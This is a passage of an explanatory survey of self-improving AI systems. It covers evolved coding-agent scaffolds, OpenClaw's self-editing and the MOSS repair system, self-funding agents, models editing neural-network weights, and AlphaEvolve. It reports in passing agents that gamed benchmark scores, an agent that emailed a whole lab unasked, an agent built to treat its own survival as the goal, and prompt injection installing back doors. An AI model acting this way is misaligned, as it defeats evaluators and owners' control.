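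The Mendel Gödel Machine raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing its weights. Liu and colleagues then gave the finished scaffold to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 96.9%. That score reflects DeepSeek-V4-Pro's own ability as well as the scaffold.

In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) evolved groups of agents rather than single agents, using pairs in their experiments. Each round, both agents share their past code changes, an attempt at an unsolved task, the log of what they did and the result. Each agent can then draw on all of this material as it edits its own code, so two parents produce two children.

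When choosing parents, Weng and colleagues favour agents that succeed where others fail. They record which tasks each agent solves and measure its novelty by how far that pattern differs from those of its four closest neighbours. They then multiply the agent's score by the square root of its novelty. An agent with a score of 0.6 and a novelty of 0.09 gets 0.18, while one with a score of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.25 gets 0.25 and is chosen first.

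The groups scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 56.7% and 68.3% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced a similar number of agents. The rise on SWE-bench from 20.0% to 71.0% overstates what self-editing achieved, because Weng and colleagues switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the run. The comparison between the two systems is fairer because the model changed at the same stage in both.

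Sharing also made the agents easier to repair. When an agent's framework had a bug, the groups fixed it in 1.4 rounds on average, compared with 5 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. This is probably because a faulty agent can learn from a partner that still works.

Weng and colleagues also compare their agents with the best human-designed agents, which scored 71.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 52.0% on Polyglot. Those agents ran on GPT-5, so the comparison reflects differences in models as well as scaffolds.

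### Self-editing without programming tests

Most of the cost of these systems comes from testing. In November 2026, Ren and colleagues introduced a system called ELITE, short for Explore-then-Integrate, in which no new agent takes a programming test until the whole process is over. One round works as follows:

1. The current agent reads its own code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific weakness.
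2. It makes each improvement separately, starting from the same code, which gives seven children.
3. Automatic checks remove children that do not run, lack a necessary function or have changed files they should not touch.
4. The agent compares the remaining children and works out which of their changes fit together, which overlap and which conflict. It writes the compatible ones into a single new version of the original code.
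5. If the new version passes a stricter set of checks, it becomes the current agent. Otherwise the old one carries on.

In one round, for example, a child had changed the terminal tool to report whether a command had failed, but the tool still froze on long output. Another child could read long output but did not report failures. The combined version returned all 100,000 lines of a test output and the correct error code.

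Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the two older machines on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer programming jobs. All three began with the same scaffold and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the scores are averages over three runs:

| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 hours | $45 |
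| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 hours | $8 |

On SWE-bench Pro, ELITE finished fewer than two tasks behind the best of the older systems. Those systems had an advantage because they had used results from the same 60 tasks to guide their search. On the other two benchmarks, which no system had used, ELITE gained 9.3 and 5.3 points, while the older systems' scores barely changed.

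A variant of ELITE suggests why. Each round, it tested its seven children on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best instead of combining them. This raised its score on that benchmark to 91.7%, the highest of all, but its Polyglot score ended at 62.0%, slightly below where it began. Ren and colleagues ran the variant only once, so the exact figures might change in another run, but the pattern is what one would expect if selecting by test results favours edits that suit the test.

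The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements had carried over between benchmarks much better in 2025. One likely reason is that its starting agent solved few tasks, so almost any sensible tool would have helped it with all kinds of programming. An agent that already solves 64% of tasks has fewer easy gains left, and more of the gains it does find may be specific to the test.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that many of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Faulty tests can reject a correct solution or accept a wrong one, so a gap of one or two tasks between these systems is very weak evidence that one is better. Machines that select agents by such tests may also keep edits that exploit the faults.

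ELITE still depends on an evaluator, though one that takes much less computation. When Ren and colleagues removed the automatic checks, its average score on SWE-bench Pro was 59.4%, no better than the starting agent's. On Polyglot, its score fell to 45.3%, almost 19 points below the starting agent's. Evidently, an agent reading its own code could judge which ideas were worth combining but could not reliably tell whether the result would run.

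Scores within a single run show little sign of growing gains. The first new version that ELITE accepted raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The next four added a net 5 points, and two of them lowered the score. The agent may have been running out of tasks it could solve, which would hide any improvement in its editing. In another run, with Claude Opus 5.5 and the established scaffold mini-swe-agent, the score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% over six accepted versions, and most of that gain came after the first version. Ren and colleagues tried seven variants of ELITE, but none had the starting agent make all the edits, so their results do not show whether ELITE's later agents are better at making improvements than the first.

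### The parts that stay fixed

None of these agents changes its model's weights. An agent can give its model better tools and more attempts, but a new model has to come from outside the agent. Zhang and colleagues accept that the model limits what its scaffold can achieve.

People also choose the tests or, in ELITE's case, write the automatic checks. Some agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiments raised their score without solving the task the score was supposed to measure, which is a good reason to keep the evaluator out of their reach. Ren and colleagues, however, mention one system that revises its evaluation criteria as it runs, the Red Queen Gödel Machine.

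The search procedure is fixed too. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a formula picks the parent, and o1 generates instructions for what the parent should change. The agents can get better at carrying out these instructions but not at choosing what to change, which may be one reason the measured feedback was modest.

Zhang and colleagues kept the search procedure fixed because of the cost. To compare two procedures, the machine would have to run each long enough to compare the agents they produce, and a single full run on SWE-bench already cost about $22,000. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points to two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that do let agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Hyperagents puts the code for solving tasks and the code for making improvements into one editable program, so an agent can change how it chooses its next edit the same way it changes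 any other tool.

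## Personal agents that edit their own software

The self-editing agents described so far worked on benchmark tasks, and nobody depended on the versions that broke. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that can change much of its own software while its owner is using it. In November 2025, Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, built the first version in about an hour. It passed WhatsApp messages to a coding agent and sent back the replies.

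OpenClaw connects to an outside language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, and people talk to it through ordinary chat apps, according to Help Net Security's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI* (2026). It can also run commands and handle files on its host computer. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 and planned to hand the project to a foundation.

### An agent that can read its own program

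For a long time, the only way to install OpenClaw was to download its source code and build it. The source was therefore on the owner's computer, where the agent could open it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Steinberger explains that he also told the agent about its scaffold, its documentation and the model it was running on. Users who disliked something could ask the agent to change it, and the agent would edit its own software.

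Steinberger had not planned this. He had been debugging OpenClaw in the same way, by asking the agent which tools it could see and what error it was getting, then telling it to read the source and find the cause. Many users sent their agents' edits to the project as pull requests, proposals to merge a change into the shared code. Some of these users had never written software, and Steinberger admits that their inexperience showed. He calls their contributions "prompt requests". His account is good evidence that people used OpenClaw to edit itself, but as an anecdote it doesn't establish how often the edits worked.

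Newer installations often lack the source. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, a documentation page from May 2026, an agent installed as a ready-made package gets only a link to the code on GitHub. The instructions for updating a source installation, which the derived project openskynet also carries, require a copy with no unrecorded edits. An owner whose agent has changed the program must discard those changes or record them before updating. Recorded changes may then need adapting to the new version.

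### The layers an agent can change

In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) sort the parts of an agent by depth. Memory, skills and tools are the shallowest, followed by the scaffold's code and then the model's weights. A deeper change can affect more of the agent's decisions, and is harder to trace or undo. OpenClaw can switch to another model, but it cannot retrain one, which leaves four layers for it to edit:

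| Layer | What it contains | When OpenClaw changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Facts, preferences and daily notes | Routinely |
| Skills | Procedures for recurring tasks, sometimes with scripts | Routinely or after approval, depending on the settings |
| Configuration | Settings such as the model and the chat channels | When its permissions allow |
| Core program | Code that routes messages and runs tools | By official update, when the owner asks |

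An OpenClaw agent's memory is a set of text files. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from the Bau Lab at Northeastern University, describes agents that write a daily log and copy the important parts into a long-term file, which they consult in later sessions. By default, OpenClaw gives most models no more than 20,000 characters of each file at the start of a session, so an agent that keeps adding notes must eventually condense them.

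A skill tells the agent how to do something. OpenClaw's developers point out that a bad skill can affect all later work of that kind, while an owner can ignore a single bad answer. They have nevertheless relaxed the checks on skills that agents write for themselves. Skill Workshop, the OpenClaw feature that manages these skills, was experimental and off by default in an early version. By the end of May 2026, agents could draft skills as proposals, and OpenClaw asked for approval before an agent put one into use, unless the owner had switched the prompt off. A later release removed approval prompts described as "redundant" in OpenClaw's release notes. According to the unofficial guide *Skill Workshop*, new skills in the stable version of early October either took effect directly or waited for the owner, depending on the settings. A test version released on 15 October dropped the proposals.

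OpenClaw 2.0, released in September, gave owners better ways to undo some changes. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) describes it as a major update. Owners can now see which conversations contributed to a memory and delete what the agent derived from those conversations, according to huizhou92's *OpenClaw 2.0 Makes Installation Easy*.

Configuration has had at least one hard limit. In the May version, the tool for editing settings blocked changes to the ones that determine when the agent needs approval to run a command. Lenat similarly put part of EURISKO out of reach of its own rules. Most of the other guidance is text that the model may fail to follow.

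The rule about the core program is of this kind. By October 2026, OpenClaw's *System prompt* told the agent to update its own installation only on explicit request, and never to modify it by running commands. That seems to rule out the self-editing Steinberger described, at least for the running copy, but an agent with permission to write files could still do it. Even in March, before this version of the rule, lispmeister observed in *Making OpenClaw Self-Aware* that OpenClaw changed its skills, settings and memory but did not reliably rewrite its core without a person involved.

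Agents also install software in their own environments. In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, a journalist forwarded voice memos to an agent, which downloaded and installed a program to transcribe them and then did so. The Bau Lab's agents set up their own email. When a restart removed files that their browser needed, they reinstalled them and wrote a startup script to prevent a repeat.

An agent that gains the ability to send email has improved at that task. It is harder to judge whether months of accumulated notes and skills make an agent better overall. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing the updated agent with a frozen copy on tasks new to both. The stories from OpenClaw's users include no such comparison.

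### MOSS

Better notes and skills cannot fix every fault. If the scaffold delivers a message to the wrong conversation, nothing in the agent's memory will correct it. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, therefore built a system that lets OpenClaw change its core program. It works like this:

1. MOSS regularly scans the agent's conversations, scores them and collects the parts that went badly. If the user complains about an answer, the agent can have that conversation scanned at once. By default, a batch closes when it has eight items.
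2. Once someone starts the repair, a separate coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, looks for the cause in OpenClaw's source. It plans a change, reviews the plan, edits the code and reviews the edit.
3. MOSS builds the new version and runs it several times on the tasks that failed, in isolation from the user's data.
4. The coding agent scores the results on four to seven points per task and compares them with the original scores. MOSS then tries again, stops because the model or the program's design is the obstacle, or declares the new version ready.
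5. If the user agrees, MOSS replaces the running program and keeps the agent's memory and settings. It then checks the new version every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. Three successful checks in a row confirm the change, and otherwise MOSS restores the last working version.

These final checks can detect a program that has crashed, but not one that runs smoothly and behaves worse. MOSS may also mark a version as ready because several attempts in a row brought no further progress, so it may offer the user a partial repair.

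Cai and colleagues tried MOSS on OpenClaw with the model DeepSeek V3.2. They used two office problems, each in Chinese and English: working out which urgent support tickets had missed their deadlines, and finding out why automatic restocking had failed. OpenClaw kept giving incomplete answers. The coding agent traced this partly to the model's tendency to put several lookups into one command, which mixed up the results.

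The repair blocked commands of that kind and added a hint whenever a result contained several items. It took 177 new lines of code, including tests, and removed one. An outside grader scored each task from 0 to 1, with a pass mark of 0.75:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Support tickets, Chinese | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Support tickets, English | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Restocking, Chinese | 0.22 | 0.46 |
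| Restocking, English | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.61 |

Each figure is an average of three attempts. The average score more than doubled after one round of repair, but only one task reached the pass mark. The same problem in Chinese scored about half as much as the English version after repair, so the repair was unreliable.

Cai and colleagues ran the test on the same four tasks that MOSS had worked from. The result is therefore evidence that MOSS can repair the failures it is given, which is its purpose, but not that OpenClaw improved in general. Blocking a type of command might have harmed tasks that used to work, but the researchers tested no other tasks. They also did not test whether a sentence in the agent's written instructions would have helped as much as the new code, although part of the repair was a written hint. The design requires the user's consent, but in this experiment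 the software gave it automatically.

Each repair is unlikely to improve later ones, because the coding agent that makes them is a separate product and does not improve when OpenClaw does. A long series of successful repairs could make OpenClaw much more useful, but the feedback ratio would stay close to zero.

### Agents that pay for their own computing

Early in 2026, a developer named Sigil Wen released Conway Research's *automaton*, an agent that has to pay for its own server and language model use from a cryptocurrency wallet. It comes with the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Wen says it also edits its own code, checks for updates and upgrades its own model, according to TBPN Digest (2026). Bankless, which covers cryptocurrency, reports that the program monitors its balance, cuts back when money is short and stops at zero.

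Reliable figures for what an Automaton earns are hard to find. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Tiphis writes as an agent that has spent over 230 hours on Conway's servers and pays for them in a digital currency tied to the dollar. The account is self-published, and a person could have written it. Wen says he bought servers for the project himself, so at least some of its money came from people. A new Automaton must also pay for computing before it has earned anything, so its first funds have to come from someone else.

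A different agent has published figures, though they too are unverified. The title of one post on the blog samiopenlife lists 79 days of operation, $2,370 spent and $50 earned. According to another post, a person set the budget at $15 a day, which had come to $870 by day 58. At that rate, 79 days would cost $1,185, exactly half the total in the title. Either way, the agent earned back less than 5% of what it cost. If it spent all its earnings on more computing and kept earning at the same rate, a $100 gift would buy between $102 and $104 of computing in total, so an agent like this depends on its sponsor.

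Bankless also objects to the Automaton's purpose, because its design makes survival the goal and useful work only a means to it. An owner might want such an agent to stop when it is no longer useful, but its instructions give it a reason to look for another way to pay for its survival.

### Self-repair and predictability

The Bau Lab's email system illustrates both sides of the argument. When the connection to the mail service crashed at three in the morning, the agents logged in again and corrected their settings without being asked. No developer could have prepared for every combination of software on every owner's computer, and an agent that waits for an official fix may repeat the same failure for weeks. But one of these agents, Mira, also used its new email account to write to everyone in the lab, again without being asked, before anyone told it to stop.

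Security is a stronger reason for caution. An agent that reads email can mistake a malicious message for an instruction, a form of attack known as prompt injection. Help Net Security reports that researchers found OpenClaw vulnerable to it. The damage may end with the task if the agent cannot change itself, but lispmeister warns that one such message could install a permanent back door in an agent that can edit and rebuild its own program. Daniel's objection in *How to handle permissions, updates, backups, and migration* is more practical. He advises owners not to let a system manage the update that restarts it, because if the update fails, the agent that was supposed to fix it may no longer run.

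Keeping the scaffold fixed would let the owner rule out one cause when an agent's behaviour changes, though the agent would still not be fully predictable, since a language model can respond differently to the same request. Self-repair is easiest to defend when a mistake is visible and simple to reverse, as with a missing browser file. A fault in the core program or the approval settings can stay hidden and affect everything the agent does, so the case for human review is much stronger there.

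As a compromise, lispmeister recommends having a second agent work on a separate copy of the program and leaving the final decision to the owner. MOSS follows a similar plan. The protection this gives depends on the owner, and many of the people who asked OpenClaw to rewrite itself had never programmed. Given 177 lines of new code, they would have to rely on the test scores, which in MOSS come from the same coding agent that wrote the change.

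## Models that change neural-network weights

If an owner can't follow the 177 lines of code that MOSS added to OpenClaw, a programmer can read them, but no expert can read a change to a model's weights in the same way. Weights are numbers that describe the connections inside the network, and a large model can have billions of them, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) explains. A single weight rarely corresponds to one fact or rule and usually plays a part in many different answers.

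For the same reason, changing the weights has broader effects than changing the scaffold. A better file-editing tool helps only when the agent edits files, but new weights can affect every task, including tasks that nobody has tested.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-WSP* that changing 16 numbers in a small model more than tripled its score on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 maths problems. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that a short program can make such an edit, so people can read the program and undo its changes. In their best result, the program added 0.5 to one setting in many of the network's layers. People can easily read that instruction, but they have to run the model on many tasks to find out how it will behave afterwards.

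Language models can read some of the structure in a network's weights. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks that play Atari games, and it named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. But when Kundu gave it the middle layers of three language models, trained on English, Python code and Japanese in Latin letters, it answered "English" in all 15 runs. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes a similar mixture of local arithmetic and guesses based on prior expectations.

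Writing weights is also less reliable than writing code. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) gave language models the source code of 20 unpublished games and asked them for agents that could play the games. The best networks they wrote for a fixed design solved 56% of the episodes on new levels, while the Python programs from the four strongest models solved 97–100%. Adding random noise the size of a single training step to the networks' weights removed most of their success.

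### SEAL

The usual way to change weights is training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them to fit a set of examples. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small number of new examples. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write the examples for its own fine-tuning. They compare their system, SEAL, to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam.

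The model's output, which they call a self-edit, contains training data and sometimes settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. SEAL has an inner loop that applies self-edits and an outer loop that trains the model to write better ones. Let θ be the model's current weights:

1. Take a passage of text and a set of questions about it. The model sees only the passage.
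2. The model writes several self-edits, for example lists of facts that follow from the passage.
3. Inner loop: for each self-edit, fine-tune a copy of the model on it. The copy now has weights θ′.
4. Ask each copy the questions without showing it the passage. The self-edit that helped most earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
5. Outer loop: after a batch of passages, fine-tune θ on the rewarded self-edits, so that the model writes more like them. Discard the copies and start again with the new θ.

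The copies are discarded, along with whatever they learned from the practice passages. The model accumulates skill at writing training material, so the outer loop directly trains its ability to improve itself. By contrast, the agents that edited their scaffolds could get better at self-improvement only as a side effect of becoming better programmers.

Zweiger and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, using passages from the question-answering benchmark SQuAD. The outer loop ran for two rounds, with 50 passages per round and five self-edits per passage. The table gives the share of questions that the model then answered correctly without seeing the passages:

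| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and notes by the model before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and notes by the model after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone had almost no effect. With single passages, the outer loop raised the score by 7.3 points over the model's first attempts at notes. With 200 passages, it raised the score by only 2.8 points, or about 27 of the 974 questions. The same model wrote the notes and learned from them, so some of the gain may come from better learning rather than better notes. Further rounds brought diminishing returns, which suggests a feedback ratio below 1.

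A second experiment used puzzles from ARC, where the model sees a few examples of a change to a grid and must apply the same change to a new one. For each self-edit, the model chose from a set of tools, such as rotating the examples or training for longer. A small Llama model solved none of the test puzzles without fine-tuning. Its self-edits succeeded 20% of the time before the outer loop and 72.5% afterwards, while settings that people had worked out earlier succeeded every time. The test used only eight puzzles with five self-edits each, so successes rose from 8 to 29 out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues had also picked puzzles that this model could solve with the right settings. The result is good evidence that a model can learn to choose its training settings, but it doesn't measure performance on ARC as a whole.

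Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, because SEAL has to fine-tune and test a whole model. The 500 self-edits in the SQuAD experiment would take about four to six hours if run one after another. Every passage also needs questions with reference answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these too. That would save labour, but the model could then earn rewards by writing easy questions, much as Lenat's rule H59 raised its worth by getting credit for other rules' discoveries.

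*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) continues this work with the newer Qwen3-8B. It notes that a self-edit could be any program, including one that gathers data or improves the scaffold. In both systems, however, the model chooses only its training data and settings, and a fixed procedure turns those into new weights. SEAL also gives the model a fixed template to fill in, so the model cannot choose what kind of self-edit to write.

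### The loss of earlier knowledge

Fine-tuning stores new and old knowledge in the same weights, so an adjustment that helps a model remember one passage can disturb what it learned from another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. An OpenClaw agent, by contrast, saves a new note without changing its old ones.

To measure forgetting, Zweiger and colleagues gave SEAL a series of passages and this time kept the new weights after each one. After every update, they retested the model on all the earlier passages. Its accuracy on those gradually declined but never collapsed completely. An owner can restore an older copy of the weights, but the model then loses everything it has learned since.

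Zweiger and colleagues had not trained SEAL to retain knowledge, so the test shows how much it forgets without any protection. They propose lowering the reward when a self-edit harms earlier tasks, or allowing only changes that barely alter the network's responses on those tasks. The first remedy would make each evaluation slower, since the copies would have to be tested on the earlier tasks as well as the new one.

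### One model edits another

On 2 November 2026, four MIT researchers, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab, published the blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 800 million weights, by writing new values directly into its network. According to the Chinese news report *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* from IT之家, Astra could analyse the weights in Python and run Qwen on practice problems up to 50 times. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that the successful session took about 20 hours.

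Qwen tends to repeat itself while it works on a problem. In an initial test, 85 of its 96 answers ran on until they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Astra linked the repetition to a direction in the output of two layers, 15 and 19. A layer's output is a long list of numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern that can be present in that list to a greater or lesser degree. If w is one column of a layer's weights and u is a direction of length 1, removing the direction gives

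w′ = w − (u · w)u.

Suppose w is (5, 0) and u is (0.6, 0.8). Then u · w is 3, so the edit subtracts 3u, or (1.8, 2.4), from w. This leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has no component in the direction u. Astra subtracted its direction from 64 columns in each of the two layers. Each column has 1,024 numbers, so the edit changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or about 0.016% of the model.

| | Before | After |
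|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Maths answers that hit the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

Nearly all of the gain in maths seems to have come from ending the repetition. The share of answers that finished rose by about 60 percentage points, more than enough to account for the 40-point rise in correct answers on MATH-500. Ling and colleagues retested Astra's edit, which scored 49.5%, along with many other edits to the same model. Almost every answer that an edit corrected was one the original Qwen had not finished.

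Astra also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely repeats itself, but raised its MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Gemma's mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single cause that a local edit could remove. A model that lacks an ability still has to acquire it through training, and laboratories increasingly use earlier models to help with that training.

Other edits fixed Qwen's repetition just as well. When Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, the score rose from 6.7% to 58.1%, although Claude changed the network's output stage instead of the direction that Astra had found. Part of Claude's edit had the same effect as raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. That part alone brought the score to about 21%. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports that tiny edits found by ordinary training methods can also stop the loops.

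Even random edits sometimes help. Ling and colleagues tried 352, and the best scored 14.0% on MATH-500. This is about the same as the simpler of Astra's two published edits, which set 256 columns to zero and scored 13.8%. None of the random edits came close to Astra's stronger edit, so luck does not explain Astra's success. Critics cited in *Mixed Signals* (2026) object more narrowly that Astra relied on running Qwen and did not diagnose the fault from Qwen's weights alone.

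In this study, Astra changed Qwen, a much smaller model. Astra's own weights stayed the same, and improving Qwen does not make Astra a better editor. The feedback ratio is therefore zero, much as it is for MOSS.

### Models that edit their own weights

To do this to itself, a model would need access to its own weights and a way to detect edits that make it worse. The edited model would then have to edit itself better than the original could. Two studies from November 2026 attempt parts of this.

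Fan and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, a Python session in which it could read and change a copy of itself. It could test each edit by answering the same practice problems with the old and new weights. In eight sessions with a final check on separate problems, it withdrew its edit in five and submitted an edit in the other three. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 new problems, again with fewer answers running out of tokens.

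All eight sessions started from the original weights, and the model doing the editing never changed, so the sessions were separate attempts rather than successive rounds of self-improvement. The submitted edits did improve in the order the model made them, which Fan and colleagues present as a model that keeps getting better, but three unrelated scores would come out in rising order by chance one time in six.

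The 27B model also repaired a copy of itself in which the researchers had overwritten eight rows of one layer with noise. The damaged copy solved no problems, the repaired copy solved 33.0%, and the original solved 58.5%. The model identified the right layer but also changed 19 other parts of the network that needed no repair. With only the necessary change, the copy would have scored 55.0%. The model's tests showed that the repair helped overall, but not that most of its parts did harm.

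Smaller models did much worse. The 2B model made no edits, and the 4B and 9B versions added random noise to their weights until they could no longer solve problems. Yet Ling and colleagues got large gains from the even smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, probably because a fixed program, rather than the model itself, evaluated the edits. The program tested every proposed edit on practice problems and kept only those that raised the score.

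In their system, the edited model also proposes the next edit, so an improvement could in principle make later ones easier. The best runs raised the GSM8K score from 11.8% to 62.2% and the MATH-500 score from 7.0% to 32.2%, but these were the luckiest of many. Runs the researchers had chosen in advance gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

The model showed little sign of understanding its edits. When the list of layers was in order, 62% of its valid edits went to the first layer on the list. It justified one edit with the sentence "The cost of one chair is $11", copied from the end of an answer it had given to a practice problem. In one version of the setup, a program that proposed random edits did as well as the model on GSM8K, but not on MATH-500.

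Ling and colleagues also ran that version with an editor that always used the original weights. On average it did about as well as the editor whose weights changed, so they found no clear feedback. When they let the best models continue for eight more rounds on maths problems, the edits the program kept made no difference on average.

This may have more to do with the use of a very small model than with the method. The 27B model chose its edits by measuring its own network, and nobody has yet reported what happens when it makes further edits to its already edited weights. Fan and colleagues leave those further rounds to future work and want a person to approve each new version before anyone uses it.

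## AlphaEvolve and the computers it runs on

A language model can help its successor without changing any weights, by speeding up the computers that train the successor. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on Google's Gemini models. Engineers give it a program, and it searches for a better version. Some of the programs it has improved help train and run Gemini.

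### How the search works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a search that goes like this:

1. A person writes a starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change.
2. The person also writes a scoring function. It runs a program and returns one or more numbers, with higher numbers for better programs.
3. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
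4. A Gemini model replies with edits. Each edit gives a passage of the code and the text that should replace it.
5. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and scores the new program. Programs that do badly on easy tests never reach the expensive ones.
6. Promising programs enter the database with their scores and can appear in later prompts.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the model supplying the mutations and the scoring function measuring fitness. To stop the database filling up with near copies of one good program, AlphaEvolve uses ideas from two older methods. One keeps the best program of each kind, and the other lets separate groups of programs develop side by side.

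In the 2025 version of AlphaEvolve, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many edits and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro added occasional better ones. The models could also write instructions for their own prompts, and these instructions evolved in a separate database. This let the system modify a small part of itself, but the rest of the search procedure stayed fixed.

Novikov and colleagues switched off parts of AlphaEvolve, one at a time, while it looked for faster ways to multiply matrices. It did worse without the evolving instructions, with the same starting program in every prompt instead of earlier successes, and with only a small model. The last result matters most for feedback, because a better Gemini can strengthen the loop only if it makes AlphaEvolve better. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, gained nothing from larger models.

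AlphaEvolve works only on problems with an automatic scoring function, and writing a good one can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months adjusting the goals and constraints they gave AlphaEvolve before it produced valid solutions.

### What it changed at Google

Four of the published results affect the computers that AlphaEvolve itself depends on:

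| What AlphaEvolve changed | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines | The rule Google was using | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered |
| Kernel for training Gemini | A version tuned by experts | Kernel 23% faster, training time 1% shorter |
| Arithmetic circuit in an AI chip | The existing design | Unnecessary bits removed, no figure for the saving |
| Kernel for running a language model | Code already optimised by a compiler | Kernel 32% faster |

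The first concerns Borg, the software that assigns jobs to the machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of processor time while it still has plenty of memory, or the other way round, and whatever is left over goes to waste. AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule to reduce this waste. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

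score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule prefers machines where the job would use both resources in proportion. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory:

| Machine | Free before the job | c | m | Score | Free during the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
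| A | 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.00 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
| B | 5 cores, 64 GB | 0.80 | 0.25 | −4.56 | 1 core, 48 GB |
| C | 16 cores, 64 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.50 | 12 cores, 48 GB |

Machine B ranks last because the job would leave it with 48 GB of free memory but only one free core to use it. Borg applies the rule only to machines that can run the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine too small for it.

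AlphaEvolve developed the rule in a simulator, using records of past workloads. Google's engineers tested it on recent records not used in the search, then introduced it across all the company's data centres. Later measurements matched the simulator's results. The rule had been in use for over a year when Google DeepMind announced the system in the post *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The engineers preferred it to a neural network partly because they could read it.

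The second result links AlphaEvolve most directly to Gemini, its own model. Training Gemini involves multiplying very large matrices, which a kernel does by cutting them into tiles small enough for the chip's fast memory. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the hardware. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the tile size using half of a collection of matrix shapes from real work, and the engineers kept the other half for testing. The rule made the kernel 23% faster on average.

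Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%, because the kernel is a small part of the work. If 23% faster means that the kernel does 1.23 times as much in the same time, its running time falls by 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7%. For that to shorten training by 1%, the kernel must have taken about 5.3% of training time, which is the most that any speedup of the kernel could have saved.

AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), the chip Google designs for AI. The designers checked the change and included it in an upcoming TPU. But Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the software used later in the design process found the same improvement independently. Finding it earlier may have helped the designers, though the finished chip would probably have been the same without AlphaEvolve.

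The fourth result speeds up attention, the central calculation in most language models. It applies to one configuration of a model that Google runs on graphics chips, and it speeds up using the model rather than training it. Human experts confirmed that the edited code was correct for every possible input.

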